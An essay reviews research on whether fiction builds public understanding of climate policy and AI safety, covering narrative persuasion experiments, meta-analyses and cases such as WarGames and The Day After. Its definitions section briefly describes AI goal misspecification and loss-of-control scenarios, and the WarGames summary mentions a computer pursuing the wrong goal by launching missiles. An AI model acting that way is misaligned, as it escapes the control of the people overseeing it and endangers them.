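# Fiction as a Way of Informing the Public about AI Safety and Climate Policy

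## What counts as public understanding

Governments are now writing laws on climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the people who will live under those laws have never read a technical report on either subject. Novelists, campaigners and some researchers think fiction can help inform them, because a novel or a film may get across what a report cannot. *Empirical Ecocriticism* (Schneider-Mayerson, Weik von Mossner and colleagues, 2023) quotes newspaper headlines such as "Stories to Save the World" and "Can Books Save the Planet?", and adds that the literary scholars who write about the power of environmental stories seldom test it on readers.

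The phrase "the power of stories" covers several effects. A story may teach someone a fact, frighten them, persuade them to support a law or lead them to protest, and any of these can happen without the others. Public understanding is fairly demanding because it means being able to explain how a problem or a policy works.

### Fiction, climate policy and AI safety

In *Fictional Narratives for Environmental Sustainability Communication*, Bilandzic and Kalch define a narrative as a representation of events in temporal and causal order, and of people with thoughts, feelings and motives. Fiction is narrative whose events and characters have no counterpart in the actual world, or at least are not presented as having one. A newspaper feature about a real family whose house flooded is a non-fiction narrative, while a film about an invented family in the same flood is fiction. Some books contain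 both. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) is mostly non-fiction, but it opens with a short invented tale about a place that has lost its wildlife to toxins.

Climate fiction is fiction, of any genre, in which human-caused climate change matters to the story. The disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) qualifies, and a short story about a couple who avoid talking about climate change at dinner would too. The German film *Hell* (2011) is a borderline case because viewers never learn what caused the extreme heat that has stripped its world of resources.

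Climate policy is what governments do to cut greenhouse gas emissions or to cope with the warming that still occurs. It includes bans (on new petrol cars, say), public spending on railways or insulation, and prices on pollution. Under a carbon tax, for example, whoever burns fossil fuel pays a fixed sum for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted.

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out a research agenda for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are running, and preparing society for failures that still occur. The harms range from cyberattacks to chatbots that reinforce a user's harmful beliefs.

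AI alignment, one part of AI safety, means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one way this can fail, called goal misspecification, in which developers specify an objective that is only an imperfect proxy for the goal they had in mind, and the system behaves in ways they did not intend. It also defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A filmgoer can be terrified of such a scenario without knowing how a badly chosen proxy might lead to it.

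### One story about a carbon tax

A short story might be set in a town of 1,000 households that taxes carbon at $50 a tonne and shares the revenue equally among them. The heroine, a bus driver, looks after her father in a draughty house. Their household emits 10 tonnes a year, so it pays $500, and she dreads the bill all winter. In the last scene she receives a cheque for $600, the household's share of the revenue.

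Those numbers are enough to work out who gains, but the reader has to do the working. A cheque of $600 for each of 1,000 households means that the town raised $600,000. At $50 a tonne, that is 12,000 tonnes, or 12 per household on average. A household that emits *e* tonnes therefore ends the year better off by

50 × (12 − *e*) dollars.

The bus driver gains $100, while a neighbour with two large cars, who emits 16 tonnes, loses $200. Both still have a reason to pollute less, because the size of the cheque hardly depends on any one household's emissions. If the bus driver insulates her loft and cuts her emissions to 9 tonnes, she saves $50 in tax and her cheque shrinks by five cents.

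A researcher could ask readers of this story at least seven different things.

| Outcome | Meaning | A question for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a fact | Recalling a piece of information | How much does the town charge per tonne? |
| Public understanding | Being able to explain how the policy works | A household emits 15 tonnes. Does it gain or lose, and why? |
| Risk perception | How likely and how serious a danger seems | How likely is climate change to damage your town, and how badly? |
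| Concern | Worry about the danger | How worried are you about climate change? |
| Policy support | Stated approval of a government measure | Are you in favour of a tax like this one? |
| Political efficacy | Belief that government responds when citizens press for something | If people here pressed for such a tax, would the council listen? |
| Action | Something the person does | Will you sign this petition now? |

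Suppose a reader comes to love the bus driver, cries at the envelope and tells the researcher that she favours the tax. Asked about the household that emits 15 tonnes, she says that it gains too, since everybody gets a cheque. In fact it pays $750 and receives $600, so it loses $150. Her support is sincere and the story caused it, but she cannot say who gains from the tax. An accountant who owns the two large cars reads the same story, understands the arithmetic and opposes the tax because he would be $200 worse off. A study that recorded only policy support would count the story as a success with her and a failure with him.

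The difference starts to matter when the policy changes. Suppose the council decides to keep a fifth of the revenue for bus shelters. The cheque falls to $480, which leaves the bus driver $20 out of pocket. The accountant could have predicted this, but not the tearful reader, who remembers only that the envelope held good news.

Real respondents show similar gaps. Bohmann, Felder and colleagues (2026), in *Information, Justice and Public Support for Carbon Tax-and-Dividend Policies*, surveyed 6,870 adults in Germany about, among other plans, a carbon price of €200 a tonne with 80% of the revenue going back to citizens. In the control group, which received only a basic description of the plan, 40% supported it. Other respondents watched a one-minute video on how such schemes work, and only 57% of viewers then answered both of two comprehension questions correctly. So plenty of people will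 back the policy on a summary, and plenty will sit through an explanation without taking it in. (The 40% no doubt includes some who understood the scheme already.)

Concern about climate change is also a poor predictor of support for climate policy. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre et al., 2024) surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries. Large majorities in every country called climate change an important problem, but in high-income countries only 37% supported a carbon tax with equal cash transfers. At most a quarter of respondents there thought low-income earners would gain from such a policy, although on average they would. Worry about the consequences of climate change explained roughly 4% of the variation in policy support, compared with 15% for the belief that one's own household would lose.

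Knowledge of climate science also predicted support only weakly. The survey questions covered, for example, whether methane is a greenhouse gas and whether halving emissions would be enough to stop warming. Beliefs about what the policies would do, and to whom, predicted support much better. A novel can therefore explain the greenhouse effect accurately without teaching its readers anything about what a tax would do.

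These are correlations, and people may adjust their beliefs about a policy to fit their existing opinion of it. But the survey also included an experiment, and its results were consistent with the correlations. A video about the local impacts of climate change made people more willing to donate money and sign a petition but barely changed their views on policy. A video explaining three policies increased support for them but did not lead to more private action.

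Fiction can raise people's concern about a subject while reducing their understanding of it. Bilandzic and Kalch describe a survey at four English cinemas, in which people who had just seen *The Day After Tomorrow* held less realistic expectations about the future British climate than people who had yet to see it. The investigators concluded that the film had raised concern "but at the price of reducing public understanding". People also judge how likely a risk is separately from how serious it is, so a film can raise one judgement and lower the other. After seeing the same film, German cinema-goers rated storms and sea level rise as more dangerous, but climate change as less likely.

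Researchers use "efficacy" for several different beliefs. A bus driver may feel sure that she can insulate her loft (self-efficacy), doubt that insulating one loft affects the climate (response efficacy), and assume that the council never listens to people like her (political efficacy). When Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues ask for environmental stories that offer more than threats, they have self-efficacy and response efficacy in mind. A story could give readers both without making them less cynical about government.

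### How researchers measure an effect

Asking people whether they understand is the easiest way to measure understanding, but it does not work well. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) argued that people typically know less about complex policies than they think. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), participants rated how much they agreed with several policies and how well they understood them. One was a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, which limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits. Participants then had to explain how a policy worked, and they became less confident in their understanding.

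The study became better known for claiming that trying to explain also made people's political views more moderate. That claim has not held up. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate it, from 2021 and 2023, and both failed. In the 2021 attempt, people did again lower their estimates of how much they understood. "I feel I understand carbon taxes better now" is therefore weak evidence of understanding in a test of fiction, and the question about the household with 15 tonnes is much better.

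The next problem is showing that a story caused a change in opinion. Suppose a survey finds that people who have read the carbon-tax story like carbon taxes more than people who haven't. This is weak evidence that the story persuaded them, because people who already like carbon taxes are more likely to pick it up, which researchers call self-selection. Bilandzic and Kalch describe a web survey in which people who had read three environmental classics, including *Silent Spring*, behaved more responsibly towards the environment, but an existing concern for nature could explain both the reading and the behaviour. Questioning a cinema audience before and after a film is better because it compares people with themselves, but it still covers only those who chose to see the film.

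Random assignment deals with self-selection. The researcher recruits 1,000 people, tosses a coin for each, and gives the carbon-tax story to those who get heads. Both groups then have roughly equal numbers of carbon-tax enthusiasts, and they are also similar in other ways, such as occupation and taste for short stories. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what they read.

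What an experiment can show depends on what the comparison group reads. Suppose 30% of people solve the 15-tonne question after an unrelated story about a lost dog, 45% after the carbon-tax story, and 60% after a one-page factsheet with the same numbers (invented figures). People learned something from the carbon-tax story, but less than others learned from the factsheet. Comparison with an unrelated story tests whether the carbon-tax story has any effect, while comparison with a factual text tests whether presenting the information as a story helps, provided both texts contain the same information. A British experiment assigned undergraduates to watch *The Day After Tomorrow*, read scientific material or do neither. Bilandzic and Kalch single out this experiment as an exception in a literature of surveys.

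Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (sd), a measure of how spread out a group's answers are. If people rate the tax from 1 to 7 with an sd of 1.5, and the story group averages 4.3 against 4.0 in the comparison group, the effect is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2 sd. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the story group is then more favourable than about 58% of the comparison group. With no effect, this would be 50%. The shift is small, and a small study cannot reliably detect it. With 50 people in each group, chance alone commonly produces gaps of about 0.2 sd, compared with about 0.06 sd when each group has 500. Because an sd measures only spread, raising worry by 0.2 sd is not the same achievement as improving comprehension by 0.2 sd.

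Results can also depend on when people are questioned. Questions asked straight after the last page capture what the reader is feeling at that moment, which may not last. The effects of the climate film *The Age of Stupid* on its audience had gone after 10 weeks, and those of two climate short stories were no longer statistically significant after a month. A result that loses significance doesn't support a claim of lasting change, but it doesn't prove that nothing remains either, especially if some participants never return for the follow-up.

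Self-selection can also bias results after random assignment. Bohmann and colleagues found that their video raised support mainly among viewers who passed the comprehension questions. Understanding the video may have produced that support, but viewers were not randomly assigned to understand it. Those who passed may have been better educated, or friendlier to the policy, before watching.

A well-run experiment can isolate a story's effects because researchers assign the story to some people who would never have opened it and withhold it from some who would have. It therefore cannot show who would choose the story in a bookshop. Rating scales also reveal little about what readers think a story means. To study this, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues recommend interviews and other qualitative methods, which suit experiences that researchers do not yet understand well enough to turn into a questionnaire.

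## How stories change beliefs

A leaflet that lists reasons to stop smoking can make smokers feel pushed, and many respond by thinking of objections, which psychologists call counterarguing. Much of the theory of narrative persuasion (a change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour caused by a story) concerns why a story about a smoker might provoke less counterarguing. Other explanations concern memory. A story may give people an example that is hard to forget, or thousands of stories may slowly shape what people think the world is like.

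### Transportation

Transportation is the absorption of a reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock made it central to a theory of persuasion in 2000. In their best-known experiment, people read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a child. Afterwards, readers had more negative beliefs about psychiatric patients, especially if the story had absorbed them.

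Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, explain the reasoning behind the theory. A reader must briefly accept a statement to understand it, and rejecting it afterwards takes effort. A reader busy picturing the scene makes less of that effort and judges what the characters say by the standards of the story's world. More absorbed readers should therefore change their minds more, and anything that breaks their absorption should weaken the effect.

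Absorbed readers agree with stories more, but only slightly. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled experiments that compared narratives with non-narrative messages such as brochures. Seven of the experiments measured absorption, which researchers call "transportation", and the narratives absorbed people more than the other messages did. But the part of the narratives' persuasive advantage explained by absorption was only 0.01, compared with 0.13 for everything else. At follow-up, absorption no longer explained a detectable part of the advantage. Seven experiments are too few to rule out absorption as a mechanism, but if it were the main route to persuasion, its effect should have been larger.

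Interrupting people tests the effect of absorption more directly than asking how absorbed they felt. Bilandzic and Kalch describe an experiment in which German students watched the film *Hell*, and some were also given mathematics tasks to disrupt their engagement. The students without the tasks reported more guilt, and guilt was associated with stronger intentions to act against climate change.

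Some people also become absorbed in stories more easily than others. Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, ran two experiments to test whether absorption depends on how much a reader seeks out strong feelings and how emotional the story is. If it does, absorbed and unabsorbed readers are partly different kinds of people, which makes simple comparisons between them hard to interpret.

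### Identification

Identification means taking on a character's point of view and aims while reading. If identification affects beliefs, the same events should shift readers' attitudes in opposite directions depending on which character's perspective they read. *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (De Graaf et al., 2012) tested this with 120 people, who read a story about two characters with opposing goals, told from one character's perspective or the other's. Perspective changed whom readers identified with, and their attitudes shifted accordingly. In a second experiment, with 200 readers and a different story, identification again linked perspective to attitudes.

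This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers assigned each reader a perspective. But changing the perspective also changes which reasons the reader sees and how sympathetically the text presents them, and those changes could shift attitudes even if identification had no effect.

Park, in *Identification as a Mechanism of Narrative Persuasion Revised*, tried to improve on the design with an extract from Doris Lessing's novel *The Fifth Child*. In it, Harriet wants to keep her wild and threatening son at home, while her husband David wants to send him to an institution. Each of 287 adults read one of five versions, which ranged from a neutral text to one that added a single parent's thoughts and feelings. In the preliminary results, changing the perspective did not work as expected. Readers who identified with one parent tended to identify with the other as well.

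In an Italian experiment, Adornetti, Deriu and colleagues (*The story effect*, 2026) randomly assigned 143 people to read the same climate story in either the first or the third person. The two groups did not differ overall in transportation, identification or persuasion. First-person readers agreed more with statements about local climate impacts, but this was one of several comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of narration, because with about 70 people in each group, a true difference of 0.33 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

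In a study by Adornetti and colleagues, identification with the protagonist was the strongest predictor of pro-climate attitudes. They call it a key mechanism of persuasion, but their design cannot establish this. They randomized the narrative voice rather than identification, and voice had no overall effect on identification. They also measured climate attitudes only after people had read the story.

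A correlation between identifying with a character and sharing the character's views does not show that the story changed anyone's mind. Suppose 100 people read a story about a climate campaigner, and 50 of them already favour strong climate action. Of those 50, 40 identify with the campaigner, as do 10 of the other 50. Even if nobody changes their mind, 80% of the readers who identified with the campaigner will favour strong action afterwards, compared with 20% of those who did not. General empathy or anxiety about the environment could create a similar pattern by making readers both more likely to identify with the campaigner and more concerned about the climate.

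A control story solves only part of this problem. *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* (Sabherwal and Shreedhar, 2022) tested short fiction, including a control story, on 903 British adults. Identification with the protagonist partly accounted for the effect. But how strongly readers identified was not randomly assigned, so identification may not have caused the effect.

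### Counterarguing

Readers absorbed in a story may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, and readers who like a character may be more open to that character's opinions. If this is right, a story should be less persuasive when its purpose is stated openly, and fiction should provoke fewer objections than news reports of the same events.

In an online experiment, narratives about four controversial political issues shifted readers' political attitudes, and some of the change remained at a later follow-up. Neither signalling the intent to persuade nor presenting the text as fiction made a difference to how much readers counterargued or how far their attitudes moved. Bilandzic and Kalch likewise conclude from earlier research that labelling a story as fact or fiction does not change its impact. In Park's study, the more absorbed readers even reported more psychological resistance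 afterwards.

Writers on narrative persuasion most often say that stories change beliefs by reducing counterarguing, meaning that readers raise fewer objections to a story's message. Experimental support for this explanation is weak, so readers may change their minds while objecting as much as they otherwise would.

### Vivid examples and cultivation

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and one well-described car-jacking comes to mind more easily than a percentage. Appel and Richter cite an experiment by Gibson and Zillmann (1994), who compared accurate statistics about the consequences of car-jackings with descriptions of particular incidents. The descriptions distorted people's picture of the crime, more so after a week than immediately. The material was news rather than fiction, but the mechanism depends only on a memorable case, not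 on absorption or a likeable character.

This explanation fits the evidence on risk perception quite well. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, pooled earlier studies and found that narrative evidence raised both risk perception and the intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on risk perception. A reader who can picture a flooded street may well rate flooding as a greater danger, even if she has learned nothing about how often it happens.

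Cultivation is the gradual effect of repeated media portrayals on what people think the world is like. The communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed the idea mainly for television. It implies that people who watch a lot of violent television will be more afraid of becoming victims of violence, and many studies have found this association. But researchers can't randomly assign people to 10 years of television, and the association may exist because fearful people stay at home and watch more. Surveys that link science fiction to views of AI face a similar problem.

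Even so, cultivation points to a weakness in experiments on single stories. If people have grown up with 40 films about murderous robots, the 41st may change nobody's mind. An experiment comparing viewers of the new film with a control group would then miss any effect of the first 40, because both groups have seen them.

### How large the effects are

*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of experiments like these) published between 1997 and 2023. The usual starting point is the meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016), which estimated how exposure to a narrative affects beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, which convert to effects of about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations.

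*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) has a much larger sample of 77 experimental comparisons and 24,380 people. It covers radio, podcasts, television and film but not print. It also separates two kinds of experiment. Most compared a story's effect with that of an unrelated message or no message at all, while 14 compared it with that of a non-narrative message giving the same information.

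| Meta-analysis | Medium | Story compared with | Beliefs (sd) | Attitudes (sd) | All outcomes (sd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | Audio, television, film | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Audio, television, film | Same information without a story | 0.01* | 0.44* | 0.23* |
| Oschatz and Marker | Print, audio, video | Non-narrative message | 0.02* | 0.17 | 0.14 |

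*Not statistically significant. The figures from Oschatz and Marker are for answers given straight after exposure.

Stories clearly do something. Whether they do more than a plain account is much less certain, and neither meta-analysis found an advantage on beliefs. That matters here because beliefs are the outcome closest to public understanding. (Rahmani and colleagues excluded studies of classroom learning, where one might have hoped to find tests of explanation.)

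Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in health research. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, they report that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. They suggest this is because statistics and beliefs both mainly involve thinking, whereas narratives and intentions have more to do with feeling.

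The effects also differed greatly between settings. In Rahmani and colleagues' data, the story effect was 0.32 sd in the laboratory and 0.11 sd in field experiments, which are closer to ordinary life, and the margin of error for the field result included zero. About three-quarters of the papers came from the United States, and many of the experiments concerned health or prejudice. The averages are therefore a rough guide at best to the effect of a climate novel.

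Results for novels and short stories conflict. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found significant effects for audio and video but not for print. Oschatz and Marker found a larger advantage for print (0.23 sd) than for audio and video (0.08 sd) immediately after exposure, although the difference could be due to chance. For fictional stories alone, the advantage over a non-narrative message was 0.07 sd at first and 0.08 sd at follow-up, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

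Stories may have a larger advantage in attracting an audience, as Rahmani and colleagues suggest. Participants in several experiments enjoyed narratives more than equivalent factual messages, but none of the experiments that compared the two formats let people choose whether to watch.

### Learning facts, true and false

Psychologists who study memory have tested people's general knowledge after having them read fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments with short stories that contained information about the real world, some of it wrong. Readers drew on the stories when they later answered questions, so they were more likely to give the correct answer if they had read a correct fact and the wrong answer if they had read an incorrect one. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect.

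Readers knew that they were drawing on the stories, but reading also increased their belief that they had known the answers before the experiment. This happened even when the answers were errors that people rarely made without having read the stories. A novel can therefore teach readers a fact or a mistake that they later think they already knew.

Readers are not good at protecting themselves from these mistakes. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) found that it did not help to warn students that the stories contained errors, or to give them simpler texts that left more attention for checking. Having them press a key whenever they spotted an error reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) highlighted phrases for readers to evaluate, and readers became more likely to repeat the highlighted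 errors.

Prior knowledge does not protect readers from a story's errors either. In an experiment reported in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people answered general-knowledge questions and later read stories that contradicted some of their correct answers. On the final test they repeated errors from the stories, even on questions they had first answered correctly and with the highest confidence.

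All of this concerns single facts, such as the price per tonne in a carbon-tax story. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, asked whether readers would also combine pieces of information and draw conclusions from them, which is closer to understanding than repeating a number is. They found that reading correct and incorrect statements affected what people remembered about related matters.

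Where the information appears in the story may also matter. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that a story encourages readers to connect its events into a mental model, which could weaken their memory of incidental details. If that is right, readers of the carbon-tax story should be more likely to remember why the bus driver's cheque exceeds her bill than to remember a figure that a neighbour mentions at the bus stop.

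### Whether effects grow with time

Some researchers think a story's influence grows after the reader has finished it. Appel and Richter tested this with "The Kidnapping", a 19-page story adapted from earlier experiments, in which a student's family and friends stage a mock kidnapping. The characters make remarks about 16 real-world topics. In each version of the story, eight remarks are true and eight are false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Of the 81 participants, 58 read the story and 23 read part of an unrelated novel.

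Half the participants rated their agreement with statements on these topics right after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later. The false remarks moved beliefs away from the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale in the first group and 0.61 points in the second. The true remarks had no significant effect in either group.

Appel and Richter describe a sleeper effect. Readers at first discount a remark because it comes from a story. Two weeks later they remember the remark but have forgotten, or no longer think about, where they read it, so they discount it less.

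The evidence for growth is weaker than the two averages suggest. Different people answered at the two times, 29 in each group, so nobody's beliefs were measured twice. The statistically significant result was that the gap between true and false remarks had widened, partly because agreement with the true ones rose slightly. Based on the published figures, the growth for the false remarks alone was 0.27 points with a standard error of about 0.18, which could easily be due to chance. The explanation also fails if labelling a story as fiction does not reduce its effect in the first place, because readers would then have no initial scepticism to forget.

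Most later evidence suggests that the effects of stories on beliefs do not grow over time. *The Influence of Fictional Narratives on Beliefs about the World*, a student thesis that also used stories with 16 topics, found that the stories persuaded readers but that delay made no difference. *Our House of Cards* cites a second report of growth, by Jensen and colleagues (2011). But Rahmani and colleagues found a decline in almost all the studies they examined that had measured both early and late effects. The effects of climate stories also fade.

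Oschatz and Marker found that narratives had about the same advantage over other messages at follow-up (0.16 sd) as at first (0.14 sd), though the effects of both may have faded together. The advantage was smaller in studies with longer delays, by 0.002 sd per day. Over 60 days that adds up to 0.12 sd, most of the advantage, although Oschatz and Marker describe the slope as close to zero.

### When stories fail to persuade

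A strong prior opinion seems to limit a story's effect, even though prior knowledge does not stop people from picking up errors from fiction. Bilandzic and Kalch describe focus groups that discussed animal rights before and after watching either the fictional film *Bold Native* or a documentary. Awareness rose slightly, but only people already sympathetic to animal protection intended to change their behaviour. Focus groups are small, and this result may reflect who finds it easy to promise a change as much as who was persuaded.

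The evidence is mixed on whether direct experience also protects people, by letting them check a story against a place or activity they know. In an early experiment, students were less willing to accept false claims when the story took place at their own university, but later experiments with the same design found that students accepted the claims wherever the story was set. The evidence is better for people who lack experience: *Imagine this* (2026), which Marsh co-wrote, reports that people use memories of fiction to imagine events they have not lived through. If so, fiction should have more influence on how people picture losing control of an AI system than on how they picture a chatbot, which many use every day.

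Stories can also fail because viewers don't find them believable. Making a catastrophe large enough to hold their attention may make it unconvincing. Bilandzic and Kalch report that focus groups who watched one of three natural-disaster films were sceptical of the extreme weather because so much else in the films was unrealistic.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Stories in Action*, which summarises a review by Walsh and colleagues, advises policymakers to make their stories feel like entertainment, because stories that feel burdensome will probably be less persuasive. Rahmani and colleagues' pooled results offer little support for this advice, since programmes made to educate or persuade had an average effect of 0.23 sd and programmes made to entertain had one of 0.24 sd. However, researchers tested the educational programmes more often in the field, where effects tend to be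 smaller, and the two groups covered different topics. Laboratory participants also tend to watch a preachy film to the end, whereas people at home can turn it off.

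## Science fiction in earlier technology debates

Experiments on readers last an afternoon or a few weeks, and most use little-known stories. Campaigners like to cite much bigger cases, in which tens of millions of people watched a film on the same night or a president was among the viewers. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the film, so the evidence has to come from diaries, memos, patents and opinion polls.

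### A test for claims of influence

To judge whether a story changed a debate, one needs to know who read or saw it, what they thought beforehand, what changed afterwards, and what else was happening at the time. Suppose a member of parliament reads a novel about a flood and then votes for higher sea walls. If he had voted for them in each of the past five years, the novel did not change his vote. If a real flood hit his constituency that month, it is hard to say how much the novel influenced him. He may quote the novel in his speech only because it illustrates what he already meant to say.

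The right evidence also depends on whom the story is supposed to have influenced. Among officials, one powerful reader may be enough, and a dated memo can record what that reader did next. Patents and recollections may show where scientists got an idea. Showing that a story influenced the public requires measuring the opinions of many people before and after it appeared, and opinion polling of that kind began only in the 1930s.

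In "The Battle of Dorking" (1871), a short story by the British army officer George Tomkyns Chesney, an old man tells his grandchildren how a German army landed in an unprepared Britain 50 years earlier and won. The forum essay *When can Fiction Change the World?*, drawing on a 2012 article by P. M. Kirkwood, reports that the Liberal government of the time strongly disliked the military preparations the story promoted. Twenty years later, such preparations had funding and the support of both main parties. The essay suggests that fiction may have helped, though the story's influence can't be firmly established.

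Chesney's short story may have had that effect, but 20 years is a long delay. He published it just after Prussia and its allies had defeated France, so newspaper readers could have drawn the same lesson from the war, and Germany kept growing stronger for the next two decades. The clearest fact about the story's influence on officials is that the government of the day did not welcome its message.

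### Officials

The film *WarGames* (1983) is a much better case. A teenager looking for new computer games dials into a US military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan saw the film in June 1983, described the plot at a meeting a few days later, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. According to Kaplan (2016), who relied on interviews and Reagan Library documents, Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed a classified directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

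In this case, dated documents connect a policy to a question that one named viewer, the president, asked because of the film. People inside the National Security Agency (NSA) had already been warning about the danger for some time, according to BRG's *Nervous System*, a consultancy's history column. So the film brought an existing warning to the president's attention, probably sooner than it would have reached him otherwise.

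The film explains much less about the policy that resulted. NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computer systems, and civil libertarians in Congress objected to giving a spy agency that job. The government almost completely abandoned the directive, and a 1987 law gave the NSA control over military computers only. People went on to fight about which agency should protect civilian computers, a question *WarGames* doesn't address.

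Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* recounts that a 1983 congressional hearing on computer security opened with a clip from *WarGames*, and suggests that lawmakers more or less based their approach on the film. This is an exaggeration, because they were also considering a real case, in which a group of young hackers known as the 414s had been breaking into computers. According to an instalment of BRG's *Nervous System*, none of the six bills that followed the hearings became law, but their ideas went into a broader crime act in 1984, which Congress amended in 1986 to create the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

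*WarGames* is also about a computer that can't tell a war game from a war and tries to launch real missiles to win. A viewer could have come away worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal, but Reagan asked about computer break-ins, and his officials investigated those.

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue in *Synthetic Experiences* (2017) that officials might learn from fiction because an absorbing story can substitute for experience. An official who has never been aboard a submarine may have spent many hours reading about one in a Tom Clancy thriller. When something unexpected happens at sea, he interprets it partly through the thriller. *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), a Lawyers, Guns & Money piece by an editor of the journal that published *Synthetic Experiences*, describes fictional narratives as mixing with factual knowledge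 and crowding it out. Daniel and Musgrave's theory fits the memory experiments in which readers repeated errors from stories and believed they had known them all along.

Daniel and Musgrave's main historical example is Clancy's influence on the foreign-policy establishment of the Reagan and Bush years. Politicians cited Clancy in Congress, and news organisations sought his views almost immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But in *Popular Culture Matters*, a symposium on their article (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist David Sylvan objects that people may have read Clancy because they already held his views. Valerie Hudson adds that officials absorb many stories, some of which contradict one another, and that public admissions of influence and factual errors traceable to a novel are not enough to show the effect of any one story.

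In their reply, Daniel and Musgrave say they chose national security officials as a hard case because sceptics would expect fiction to matter least at the top of government. This is a sensible reason, but it does not show what those officials believed before they read the books. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, citing Musgrave, says that Clancy had much less influence on Republican policymakers under George W. Bush, when they favoured pre-emptive wars that he thought were a bad idea. This is roughly what one would expect if officials mostly quote novelists who agree with them.

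Officials also influence fiction. Kathleen Brennan, another contributor to the symposium, cites a count of more than 800 feature films that the US Department of Defense supported between 1911 and 2017. When an official's view of the armed forces resembles a film's, the reason may be that the armed forces helped to write the film.

### Scientists

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a world war fought with atomic bombs, decades before anyone knew how to build one. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. In London in September 1933, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split further atoms. This sequence of events is not enough to conclude that the novel gave him the idea for the bomb.

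Szilard's own recollections support a narrower claim, since he said that Wells's novel had impressed him but that he had taken it as fiction. A newspaper report set him thinking. In it, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms. The novel had no neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932. Wells had taken his physics from the chemist Frederick Soddy's popular writing on radium, so even the general idea of atomic energy had come from a scientist.

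Szilard did credit Wells with influencing his decision to keep the chain reaction secret. He patented it and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, and he later explained that he knew what the invention would mean because he had read Wells. This is quite plausible, since the novel had shown him a consequence of atomic energy and he acted to delay it. Still, the evidence is his own memory, recorded long afterwards, and he had other reasons to keep a weapon secret, having just watched the Nazis take power in Germany.

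Claims that fiction inspired a whole profession are harder to assess. *When can Fiction Change the World?* reports that Isaac Asimov's robot stories "supposedly" inspired many founders of robotics. But children who like machines tend to like stories about them, and some would have become engineers without the stories.

### The Day After

The US network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The television film shows ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception by audiences. The television producer and academic David Craig has written a book subtitled "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War". Interviewed for GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), he said that a fictional film could reach a larger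 audience than news programmes about the arms race. He is surely right about the audience, but the claim in his subtitle also needs evidence about policy, and much of that argument concerns Reagan.

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with changing his mind often quote those words. He then wrote that, in his view, America must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. Deterrence, the threat of retaliation against any attacker, was already his policy.

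Reagan was blunter in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast of *The Day After*. He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over", meaning that the administration would present it as a reason to carry on as before. Secretary of State George Shultz did so on ABC straight after the film. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said this had been the basis of US policy for decades.

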